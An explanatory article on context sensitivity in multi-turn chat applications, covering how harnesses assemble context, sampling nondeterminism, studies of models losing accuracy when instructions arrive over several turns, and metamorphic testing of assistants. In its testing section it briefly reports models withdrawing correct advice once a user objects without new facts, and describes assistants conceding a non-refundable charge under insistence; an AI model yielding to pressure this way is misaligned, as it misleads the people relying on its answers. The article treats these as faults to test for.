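# Context Sensitivity in Multi-Turn Chat Applications: Testing, Monitoring and Mitigation

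## What a chat model receives at each turn

Context sensitivity is how much a chat model's behaviour on a request changes when the rest of the text it receives changes. A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, and a chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to answer messages. ChatGPT, Claude and many customer-service assistants, tutoring programs and coding tools run on chat models.

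Much of this sensitivity is necessary, since a request like "make it shorter" means nothing without the earlier text. But some of it is a fault, as when an assistant repeats its own early mistake, stops following an instruction from ten messages back, or answers a question correctly when it comes first but wrongly after small talk. A developer who tests with single messages will not find these faults, because each takes several messages to produce.

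A chat model ordinarily keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise says that the developer's program always sends Claude the full conversation. The software that sends it is the *harness*, which also assembles the text, runs any tools the model calls for and stores the conversation. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it produces one reply. A *turn* is one user message together with the assistant's reply to it, and the *history* is the part of the context made up of earlier turns.

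### Three turns with a hotel assistant

Suppose a hotel has a chat assistant on its website. In the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that guests normally never see, the developer tells the model to be brief and to answer only questions about the hotel. A guest asks whether she can check out late on Sunday. The harness searches the hotel's documents, finds the page on late check-out and sends it to the model with her question. She then asks whether she can leave her bags afterwards, and finally how much both cost together.

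| Request | Text the harness sends | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| First | System prompt; hotel's page on late check-out; question about late check-out | "Yes, until 2 pm, for £20." |
| Second | System prompt; question about late check-out; "Yes, until 2 pm, for £20."; hotel's page on luggage; question about bags | "Yes, until 6 pm, for £5." |
| Third | System prompt; question about late check-out; "Yes, until 2 pm, for £20."; question about bags; "Yes, until 6 pm, for £5."; question about the total | "£25." |

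The model's first reply becomes part of the input to the next two requests. This harness attaches a hotel page only to the question that called for it, so the third request contains neither page, and its only record of the late check-out price is what the model wrote earlier. If the model had wrongly written £30 the first time, nothing in the third request would mark that figure as an error, and the model would probably tell the guest that she owes £35.

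Each request repeats everything before it, so the context grows with every turn. In Anthropic's sample conversation, the first request is a greeting of 12 tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude.) The second request contains the greeting, Claude's "Hello!" and a new question, and comes to 30 tokens. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, Bolin (2026) acknowledges that the total text sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. The *context window* is the most text a model can handle in one request, including its reply. On current Claude models it is a million tokens. Many harnesses begin to cut or summarise the history well before a long conversation reaches that limit.

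Providers now offer to store the conversation, so the developer's program can send only the newest message. OpenAI does this with conversation objects, and Anthropic introduced a trial version of its message threads on 2 November 2026 (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The model still works from the whole history, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as input, even if the developer's program did not resend it.

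### The parts the user never typed

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in the request takes up room in the context: the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents, and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Each message has a role, a label for its supposed source. Under OpenAI's API reference, instructions labelled "system" or "developer" take precedence over those labelled "user", and messages labelled "assistant" count as the model's own earlier output. The label doesn't prove where a message came from, because Anthropic lets developers write assistant messages that Claude never produced, and Claude receives them in the same form as real ones. Hugging Face's documentation explains that, before any of this reaches a model, software converts the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each message starts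 and its role.

A model can receive a lot of text before the user's first message. In Codex, the harness starts with a message about file permissions and network access. It may then add the developer's own instructions, followed by a set of "user instructions" collected from several sources. Next, it adds a note that gives the working folder and the type of shell. This note has the "user" role, though no user wrote it. The harness then appends the user's actual request.

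A single turn, which the user sees as one question and one answer, can also involve many contexts. When the model outputs a tool call, say to read a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and runs the model again on the longer context. Bolin notes that one turn might include hundreds of such calls.

Retrieved documents and stored memory also enter the context as text. In retrieval, a component searches a collection when the user's message arrives and passes what it finds to the model. According to Anthropic's glossary, this component need not be the model itself. Stored memory consists of notes saved from earlier work or conversations, such as a guest's usual room. The harness adds these notes to later contexts.

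Earlier reasoning is the least visible part of what a chat model receives. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and whether they receive it again on the next turn depends on the model. Newer Claude models keep it by default, while for older ones Anthropic's servers remove it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each stretch of kept reasoning is tied to the exact text that preceded it, to the models able to read it and, for some models, to the customer's account. If a developer edits an earlier message, the request may fail, or the servers may accept it but drop the reasoning. If a conversation switches partway from Claude Fable 5.2 to an older model, the servers drop Fable's reasoning without returning an error, and the older model replies without it. Two users can therefore see identical conversations while their models receive different text.

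### Why the same context gives different replies

Even a context that matches to the last character does not fix the reply. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. This is *sampling*, and a number called the *temperature* controls how adventurous it is. If the model gives token *i* the raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T the token's probability is

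pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Temperature 0 is shorthand for always choosing the most likely token, which in theory removes chance.

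Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked an open model 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The differences came from other traffic on the server, which processes many people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Each token then becomes context for the next, so the replies drift further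 apart. When the researchers switched to routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a separate speed test the modified system took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

The effect of rounding depends on how confident the model's predictions are. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

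Developers may not be able to set the temperature. GPT-5 does not offer the setting, and Anthropic's interface rejects any value but 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to the programming site Real Python. Applications built on these models therefore have to work despite variation between runs.

### Telling a context effect from chance

At each turn, a chat model receives the user's latest request, *x*, and the rest of the context, *c*. The model and its sampling settings determine a probability distribution over replies, p(reply | c, x). Random variation is the spread within this distribution. Context sensitivity is the difference between p(reply | c, x) and p(reply | c′, x), where the request stays the same and the rest of the context changes from *c* to *c′*. This definition covers both welcome and unwelcome differences.

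*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and later asked the model to use a rival method, t-SNE, instead. When the context for the later request included the model's previous reply, the model carried over a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, the model wrote correct code.

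One pair of replies like this can illustrate the idea but cannot establish a difference. Suppose the hotel assistant adds up the bill correctly 95% of the time in a short conversation and 60% of the time in a long one. A tester who tries each once will see two correct answers in 57% of cases (0.95 × 0.60) and miss a serious context effect. A tester can also make the opposite error. If the assistant is right 80% of the time in both conversations, trying each once will give one right and one wrong answer in 32% of cases (2 × 0.80 × 0.20), and the tester will wrongly attribute the difference to context.

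The remedy is to repeat each context as well as vary it. *LLMbench* (2026), a research tool for comparing model outputs, has a mode for each. One sends an identical prompt between three and twenty times. The other makes small changes to the prompt, such as adding "please" or altering the punctuation, and ranks the results by how much they differ from the original output. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures both kinds of variation for two small, older models. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with exact repeats and 57% with altered prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 9% and 27%, so altering the input had an effect beyond chance in both models. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text whether or not the prompt had changed, so counting distinct texts could no longer separate the effect of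 the altered prompt from chance variation. At ordinary settings it is more useful to compare how often the replies are right, since two replies can be worded very differently and be equally good.

The two sources of variation also interact during a conversation. Words chosen by chance in the first reply are part of the history by the second turn, so they influence later replies. Two guests who type the same three messages may therefore be in quite different conversations by the third.

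### Reliability and average quality

Average quality is how well an application does over many requests from many people. Reliability is how often it works for a given user and request on a given day. For example, two hotel assistants might each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first is always wrong about parking, the subject of one question in ten, and always right about everything else. The second has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. A guest who asks the first assistant about parking will never get a correct answer, while any guest might get a wrong answer from the second.

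A model's average success rate can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs of the same task. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

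The definition includes "today" because the software around a model changes, and the changes can reach users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant that reached different groups of users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

### Where the context can go wrong

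Users can cause problems by giving the details of a request a few at a time, changing their minds, or confidently stating something false. The model can also cause problems, because a wrong guess in one reply becomes part of the input for the next. Retrieval can add a page that is out of date or answers a slightly different question, and memory can add a note that was true when it was saved but no longer is.

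Even when all of these are sound, the harness can damage the context. It may cut the history in the wrong place, put text under the wrong role, leave out a tool result or discard earlier reasoning. Some selection is expected. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the whole conversation and choose the relevant part for each request. Faults here are hard to spot from a saved conversation, because the saved copy may be complete when the context was not. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, for example, the server edits the history just before the model receives it, while the developer's program keeps the unedited version.

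## How much performance changes between one message and a conversation

A researcher can measure how much a conversation lowers a model's performance by giving it the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, did this with 15 models and found that scores fell by 39% on average. Much of the later work repeats or disputes their experiment.

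### The same task asked three ways

The researchers took instructions from existing single-message tests and split each one into *shards*, short messages that each add a detail. One of the originals is a maths problem about how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. In the sharded version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate. A model that answers as soon as it has the speed and the target will give three hours, and will have to change its answer to five after the message about melting.

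The experiment tested each instruction under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the *concatenated* condition, it received all the shards in one message, as bullet points. In the *sharded* condition, it received them over several turns from a simulated user, a language model playing the user. The simulated user had access to the whole instruction but revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation so far.

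The concatenated condition tests whether rewriting the task as shards lowers scores by itself. If the rewriting had lost information or made the task harder to read, scores would fall in this condition too, so a loss that appears only in the sharded condition has to come from the conversation.

The researchers tested the models on six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task. They ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations at a cost of about $5,000. The system prompt did not state that details would arrive gradually. Outside the summarising task, most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens, so a crowded context window cannot explain the results.

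The scoring favours the sharded condition. Software checked each reply for an attempted answer and scored any it found. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out, and its final score was the best of any turn. A model that receives five shards therefore gets up to five tries, and a lucky guess counts in full, while a model that receives everything at once gets one try. Real users lack this advantage because they usually don't know which of five answers is right.

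### What the 15 models lost

The table shows the scores Laban and colleagues published, averaged over all the models tested on each task. Scores run from 0 to 100. The first four tasks have right and wrong answers, while captions and summaries can earn partial credit.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Write a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
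| Write calls to software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solve a school maths problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Write a caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarise about 20 documents, with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95% of those in the full condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The 39% figure is the average of the proportional losses. The paper's introduction also describes a drop from about 90 to 65, which is a loss of only 28%. That drop matches the stronger models' results on code and maths better than the overall averages, which are about 66 in the full condition and 39 in the sharded one.

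Stronger models did not hold up noticeably better than weaker ones when the instruction came in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest when the whole instruction came in one message, kept 64.5% of its score, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The two models that reason before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The size of the drop depended on the combination of model and task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 78 to 66 on Python functions, but from 95 to 33 on tool calls.

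The averages don't show how much less consistent the models became. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one task, so it describes a good run. *Unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the sharded setting, aptitude fell by about 15% while unreliability rose by 112%, to around 50 points. The models could often still do the task in a good run, but their bad runs became more common and much worse. Setting the temperature to 0 did not fix this.

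In a further experiment, the researchers took 31 instructions, divided the details of each among one to eight messages, and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The researchers conclude that any conversation in which the user's first message leaves something out is at risk from the second turn. But all 31 instructions had exactly eight details, when three to five is typical, so each half of a two-message version still contained a lot. The experiment doesn't show that splitting a simple request in two would increase unreliability as much.

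### Why the models got lost

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, proposes four causes based on a review of the recorded conversations.

One cause of the drop is that models answer too soon. On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 31 on average, against 64 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses stay in the context. In one maths conversation, Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. It kept revising what it had made up as the real details arrived, and ended by giving the calories for one kind of muffin when the user had asked for a total.

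The models also built on their old attempts when they should have started again. Their answers got longer with each try, and by the end of a conversation were 20 to 300% longer than single-message answers to the same tasks. Even correct answers were padded; correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in the sharded condition, compared with 668 in the full one.

A third cause is that models make too little use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, each turn added new documents. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for documents from the second and third turns.

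Finally, on five of the six tasks, scores were 10 to 50% higher in the conversations where the model's replies were shortest than in those where they were longest. Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. The exception was tool calls, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest.

These are all correlations. The comparison of long and short replies controls for the difficulty of the problem, because it ranks ten runs of the same model on the same instruction. The comparison of early and late answers pools different problems, so difficulty may explain the difference if models answer easy and hard problems at different points. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of earlier replies more directly by replacing them with a neutral phrase, which helped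 in some conversations and did harm in others.

A model can work through several turns without performing worse. Laban and Hayashi also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, two sentences per turn, and both models did at least as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new pair of sentences doesn't change the earlier translation, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the problem about Jay. Applications in which users refine one product over several messages, such as a piece of code or a travel plan, are therefore more likely to lose performance than those in which each message is a separate task.

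### Newer models

The 15 models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The experiment is easy to repeat because Microsoft has made the code public as *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

Laban's team has repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the loss as the difference between sharded and concatenated scores, while the original 39% compared sharded scores with full ones. Measured against concatenated scores, the older models' loss was about 36%.

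In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91 with one message to 48.5 in a conversation, a loss of 47%, while the older GPT-4o-mini lost 38%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons before it replies, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

The most recent figures come from September 2026, when Li and colleagues gave all six tasks to five models. They report the difference between full and sharded scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

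| Model | Gap between full and sharded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

Grok 4.5 had the highest score of the five models when it received the whole instruction at once, but Luna's score fell less in conversation. A developer who picks a model by its single-message score may therefore not get the one whose performance drops least in conversation. Scores on tool calls and database queries again fell substantially for every model, while the drops on code and maths varied more between models.

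Luna's 0.137 is a difference in points, while the original 39% is a proportion, so the two figures don't show that the problem has shrunk by two thirds. Li and colleagues also scored only the last answer and ran the models at temperature 0. GPT-4o's results show how much the method matters, since its gap is 0.19 in the newer study and works out at about 0.28 in the original. It is safer to compare models within the newer study, where Luna's gap is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's.

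All these tasks have fairly definite answers, so they don't show whether models also get worse at ordinary chat. *TurnWise* (2026) suggests that they do. It compares a model's replies in a conversation with the same model's replies to single messages, so that a model isn't marked down for being weak overall. GPT-5 Chat did worse in conversation, as did Llama 3.1, which scores poorly on single messages, and GPT-4.1, which scores well.

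### When a search depends on the conversation too

Retrieval adds another way to fail, because a vague message makes a poor search query. If the hotel guest from the previous section asks "how much for both?", a search on those words alone is unlikely to find the pages on late check-out and luggage.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the sharded experiment to 750 questions that require combining several facts. One clue describes a work as created by whoever voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire, so the system has to identify the actor before it can identify the work. They tested ten models, with seven retrieval methods and without retrieval, in 1.5 million simulated conversations. They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, scaled here from 0 to 100.

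The average score fell by 11.7% (5.1 points) from full to sharded when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. Using all the messages was better for six of the seven methods, the exception being BM25, a traditional search method that matches keywords. With all the messages, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, the pattern that Laban and colleagues found without retrieval.

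Handa and Azad used the concatenated condition to separate two losses, one caused by rewording the question as clues and the other by spreading the clues over turns. The table shows three of the retrieval methods, with all the user's messages as the search text. A negative number is a gain.

| Retrieval method | Full score | Lost to rewording | Lost to spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
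| BM25 (matches keywords) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (a language model first picks out the names in the question) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

In the original experiment, rewording lowered scores slightly, while conversation lowered them a lot. In this study, averaged over the seven retrieval methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the clues over turns recovered about 0.6 of those points. This is probably because every turn triggers a new search, which may find a page that an earlier one missed. The study also kept the original practice of scoring the best result from any turn, which helps too.

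The conversation still lowers performance, but the extra searches hide the loss. When Handa and Azad compared only cases where both the full and sharded versions had found every passage they needed, the sharded version scored 11.6 points lower. The models had the evidence but failed to put it together. A developer who sees wrong answers in a retrieval application should therefore check what the search returned before blaming the search or the model.

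Single-message scores were also a poor guide to how much performance dropped in conversation. HippoRAG2, the best retrieval method in the full condition, lost the most. GPT-5.6 Luna was the best model in both conditions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 31B, fifth in the full condition, lost 0.7. Gemma's average makes it look slightly better than it was, since its unreliability nearly doubled.

### How far this applies to real conversations

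The simulated user in these experiments doesn't talk like a real person. Laban and colleagues accept this and call their experiment a stress test. They think it probably understates the real problem, because the simulated user's requirements never change and it always supplies every detail by the end. That may be right, but other features of the design tend to exaggerate the problem. Real people often give several details at once, and they can object when a reply goes wrong. A guest who asks about a double room and gets the price of a twin will usually point out the mistake, whereas the simulated user moves on to the next shard.

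Some of the more specific worries turn out to be minor. The researchers read 200 of the simulated conversations and found that errors in the simulation had hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them. The order of the shards can also explain only a small part of the loss. Liu and colleagues objected that this order was unnatural and rearranged the shards into a logical one. GPT-4o-mini then averaged 53.6 on the four tasks, compared with 50.4 in the original experiment. In both experiments, it averaged 86.9 when it received the full instruction in one message.

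There is also some evidence that people leave out information. Laban and Hayashi cite an experiment in which people had to put fully specified questions to a chat model in their own words, and included all the information only 34% of the time.

Models did worse when they received information gradually than when they received it all at once, and this held across several research groups, several generations of models and both orders of shards. This general finding is much better supported than the 39% figure, which is not a forecast for any particular application. The two studies that measured aptitude and unreliability both found that most of the decline was in consistency.

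A different objection is that many real messages don't depend on earlier ones. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues analysed, 36.4% of user messages made sense on their own, and many of the others needed only the previous exchange. This limits the reach of the sharded experiment, which tests single instructions revealed over several messages, not unrelated requests such as one for a recipe followed by one for a capital city.

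A message that makes sense on its own can get a worse answer because of what came before it. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) describes experiments in which models saw unrelated text before answering questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When that text contained other questions, accuracy fell by as much as 73% for some models. Casual chat did less damage to Gemini Pro, the most accurate of the six models, lowering its accuracy by 5.7%. Large models were as susceptible as small ones. Chat affected Claude Haiku the least, but Haiku was also the least accurate to begin with, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

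A short stretch of casual chat produced most of the effect, and adding more, up to 64,000 tokens, changed little. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model gives some of its correct answers with low confidence, so almost any earlier text can change them. The models in this study are old, and the size of the drops may not carry over to current ones. The test is easy to repeat, though, since it needs only a question with a known answer and some irrelevant text before it.

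### Lost ability or misread intent

Liu and colleagues accept that performance drops but dispute the reason. In their view the models remain able to do the tasks and fail to work out what the user wants. They write the probability of a reply *R*, given the context *C*, as a sum over everything the user might intend, *I*:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

Here P(R | I) describes how well the model does a task once the task is clear, and P(I | C) describes how well it works out the task from the conversation. Suppose a model solves clearly stated problems 95% of the time but identifies the user's problem in only 60% of conversations. If it fails whenever it misreads the problem, it will succeed in 57% of conversations, even though its skill at solving problems hasn't changed.

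On this account, guessing early is reasonable because developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. A model that lacks a detail therefore fills it in with whatever a typical user would want. This causes problems when the user's next message adds a detail without rejecting the guess, and the model proceeds as if the user had approved it.

Models did nearly as well when the shards were combined into one message as they did with the original instruction, so they could do the tasks. Simple forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that looked up facts from earlier in the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5. It rose to 73.9 when another language model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request.

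They go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the details that users omit are absent from the context. That is true in the middle of a sharded conversation, when nobody could know that Jay's snowballs melt, but by the end the user has supplied everything. Their own rewriting model counts against the claim, because it succeeded with the same conversation and only general rules drawn from a few examples. They also cite a loss of about 60% that hardly varies between models, but in the scores they reanalysed, 61% is the average share that models kept.

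Training has since closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in a conversation as they do when given the whole request at once. In conversation, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance, which the training left largely intact. It is not yet known whether the same training would work as well on the largest models.

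## Deciding which changes in behaviour count as faults

Most tasks in the sharded experiments had a known right answer, so a lower score meant more mistakes. In a working application, context ought to change some answers, and testers who don't decide which ones before reading the replies can excuse almost anything. Context sensitivity is *unwanted* when behaviour changes because of context that should not have mattered, or stays the same when the context should have changed it.

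Before testing, the developer therefore has to write down what should happen. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (2026), a thesis outline, notes that conversational systems usually lack well-formalised requirements, especially ones that link conversations to functions. Without requirements, whoever writes the tests makes them up. In *AdaT²*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined tests that a language model had written after exploring an assistant. Between 22% and 36% of the tests expected behaviour, such as asking for a missing detail, that the assistant's instructions, tools and documents did not define, so failing one of them may not indicate a fault.

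### One refund question in four conversations

Suppose an online shop's assistant answers questions about refunds and can issue them. A customer who returns an unopened item within 30 days of delivery gets the price back, but not the delivery charge. The assistant can see what the customer paid but not when the parcel arrived, so it has to ask for the delivery date. A tester ends four conversations with the same question, "Can I get a refund on my unopened kettle?" The kettle cost £40, plus £5 for delivery.

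| What comes before the question | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, £40, if the kettle arrived in the last 30 days |
| Ten turns about delivery times for a different order | The same |
| The customer asks for the £5 as well, hears that it is not refundable, and insists | The same |
| The customer mentions that the kettle arrived 45 days ago | No |

The first three answers must agree on whether a refund is due, how much it is and on what condition, though their wording can vary. The fourth answer must differ. An assistant that says yes every time fails the fourth conversation, and one that gives up the £5 fails the third. Agreement isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that refuses everybody is also consistent. As before, the tester compares success rates rather than single replies.

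Insistence has its own row because models do give in to it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same tasks with different simulated users. On one question about financial hedging, 17 answers initially matched the experts' preferred advice, and the models withdrew 16 of them after the client objected without offering any new facts. The researchers picked out this one question as an example, but it involved many current models.

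The fourth row tests what Lin and colleagues call a boundary. Each condition in a policy divides requests into two groups that the assistant must handle differently, and the conversation can move a request from one to the other. In their banking example, a customer asks to raise the daily limit on a cash card. The right response depends on whether the assistant has already raised it in the last 24 hours. A thorough tester covers both sides of each boundary, so the refund tests should include a kettle that arrived 30 days ago and one that arrived 31 days ago.

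### From metamorphic testing to conversations

Checking a program's answers against each other is an old idea in software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a report that dates from 1998, proposed building new tests from ones a program had apparently passed. The method doesn't assume that the tester can look up the right answer. For example, the sine of an angle equals the sine of 180° minus that angle, so a program that gives different sines for 50° and 130° has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.

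Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this to language software in a method called CheckList. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. The researchers ran both tests on programs that rate messages as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the rating from Google's program in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should never make a tweet's rating more positive, but it raised the program's rating by more than the permitted margin in 34.6% of cases. In the refund example, the first three conversations make up an invariance test and the fourth is a directional expectation test.

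Conversation makes this harder because an edit to the history can change the meaning of some later questions but not others. Removing a turn about Alex has no effect on "What is the capital of France?" but may turn "How old is he?" into a question about Bob. *MORTAR* (Guo, Aleti and colleagues, 2024) shuffles, deletes and repeats the questions in a conversation, then has a language model rewrite each question so that it makes sense on its own. If the question's meaning is the same as before the edit, the answer should stay the same; otherwise it should change. This method found 51% more bugs per test case than the best single-message method in the comparison.

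The method covers only questions with one factual answer, and even then the second rule can raise a false alarm, since Alex and Bob may both be 40. Stating the new answer in the requirement avoids this problem. People who write tests by hand still need to check the history. If the ten turns about delivery mention when the kettle arrived, the two conversations are no longer comparable.

A requirement can also cover more than the text of the reply. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that compare an assistant's actions and the state of the system. For the shop, such a test would check whether the assistant actually paid out any money.

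### A list for each kind of request

The shop can write the same sort of rule for everything its assistant does. Three entries might look like this:

| Request | Must leave the answer alone | Must change the answer | May change it or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this item refundable? | Talk about other orders; insistence; a claim that staff have already agreed | Delivery date; opened packaging | An offer of an exchange or of a manager |
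| Which kettle should I buy? | An earlier dispute over a refund | Budget; who the kettle is for | Which of two equally suitable kettles comes first |
| Send my order to a new address | Small talk before the customer confirms | A correction; a failed identity check | Repeating the full address or only the postcode |

Published test cases are a good source of entries for the first list. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer claims in a support ticket comment that a staff member has agreed to a full refund and a discount. An assistant that summarises the ticket must not report this unverified claim as an agreement. Stored memory can also mislead an assistant. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes cases in which an assistant remembers full refunds for lost parcels and wrongly extends them to customers who signed for their delivery.

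Other entries depend on the business. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) describes a customer who asks for a refund and writes only "Item is defective". The account page shows 50 orders, one earlier refund and an instruction to approve reasonable requests, so the right decision is to approve. In a shop whose policy ignores loyalty, the same history should not change the decision. In five of the 132 customer-service cases that Deng and colleagues used, the correct action even depends on whether the customer keeps pushing.

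### Faults that no single turn reveals

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe three faults that are invisible in any single turn: asking for a detail the customer has already given, such as an order number; contradicting an earlier commitment; and failing to notice that a customer is repeating a question because the assistant hasn't helped. They therefore judge the conversation as a whole, including how it ends. The refund requirements should also cover the whole conversation, with entries such as "does not ask again for a detail the customer has given".

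*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) adds three more specific faults. Myung tested nine models on three kinds of request, presenting each kind both as single messages and within longer conversations.

*Instruction drift* occurs when a model stops following a standing instruction. For example, a user asks for at most five sentences in every answer, chats about other things, then asks about the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire and gets thirteen sentences. On average, the models kept to the limit in 76% of single messages and 40% of conversations.

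Models also called the wrong tool after a change of topic. When a user asked for a share price and then asked about the weather in Paris, the model used the share-price tool again. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 76%, though it barely fell for the larger commercial models.

The third fault is overwriting a detail. A user books a table for 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then adds a person to the party. The booking should still be for 7 pm, but a model can change it to 6 pm. Accuracy on such bookings fell from 98% to 92%. The paper's list of examples gives 6 pm as the correct time, probably because someone swapped two columns. If a requirement contained the same mistake, testers would mark correct replies as faults.

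The models in Myung's study are old, so the types of fault are more useful than the rates.

A model can miss a change of topic by failing to detect it or by treating earlier messages as still relevant. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Beyond Continuity*. They joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another and asked ten models, at each new message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier messages were still relevant. No earlier messages were relevant at the point where the second conversation began. GPT-4o-mini was fairly good at spotting the change in personal chats, but it still listed earlier messages as relevant every time. Most models were also worse at spotting a change the later it came.

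The study didn't test whether this carry-over made the answers worse, and it treated every change of topic as complete. But someone who asks about delivery and then asks for a refund often means the same order, and an assistant that loses the order number is also at fault. A requirement for topic changes therefore has to list what should carry over.

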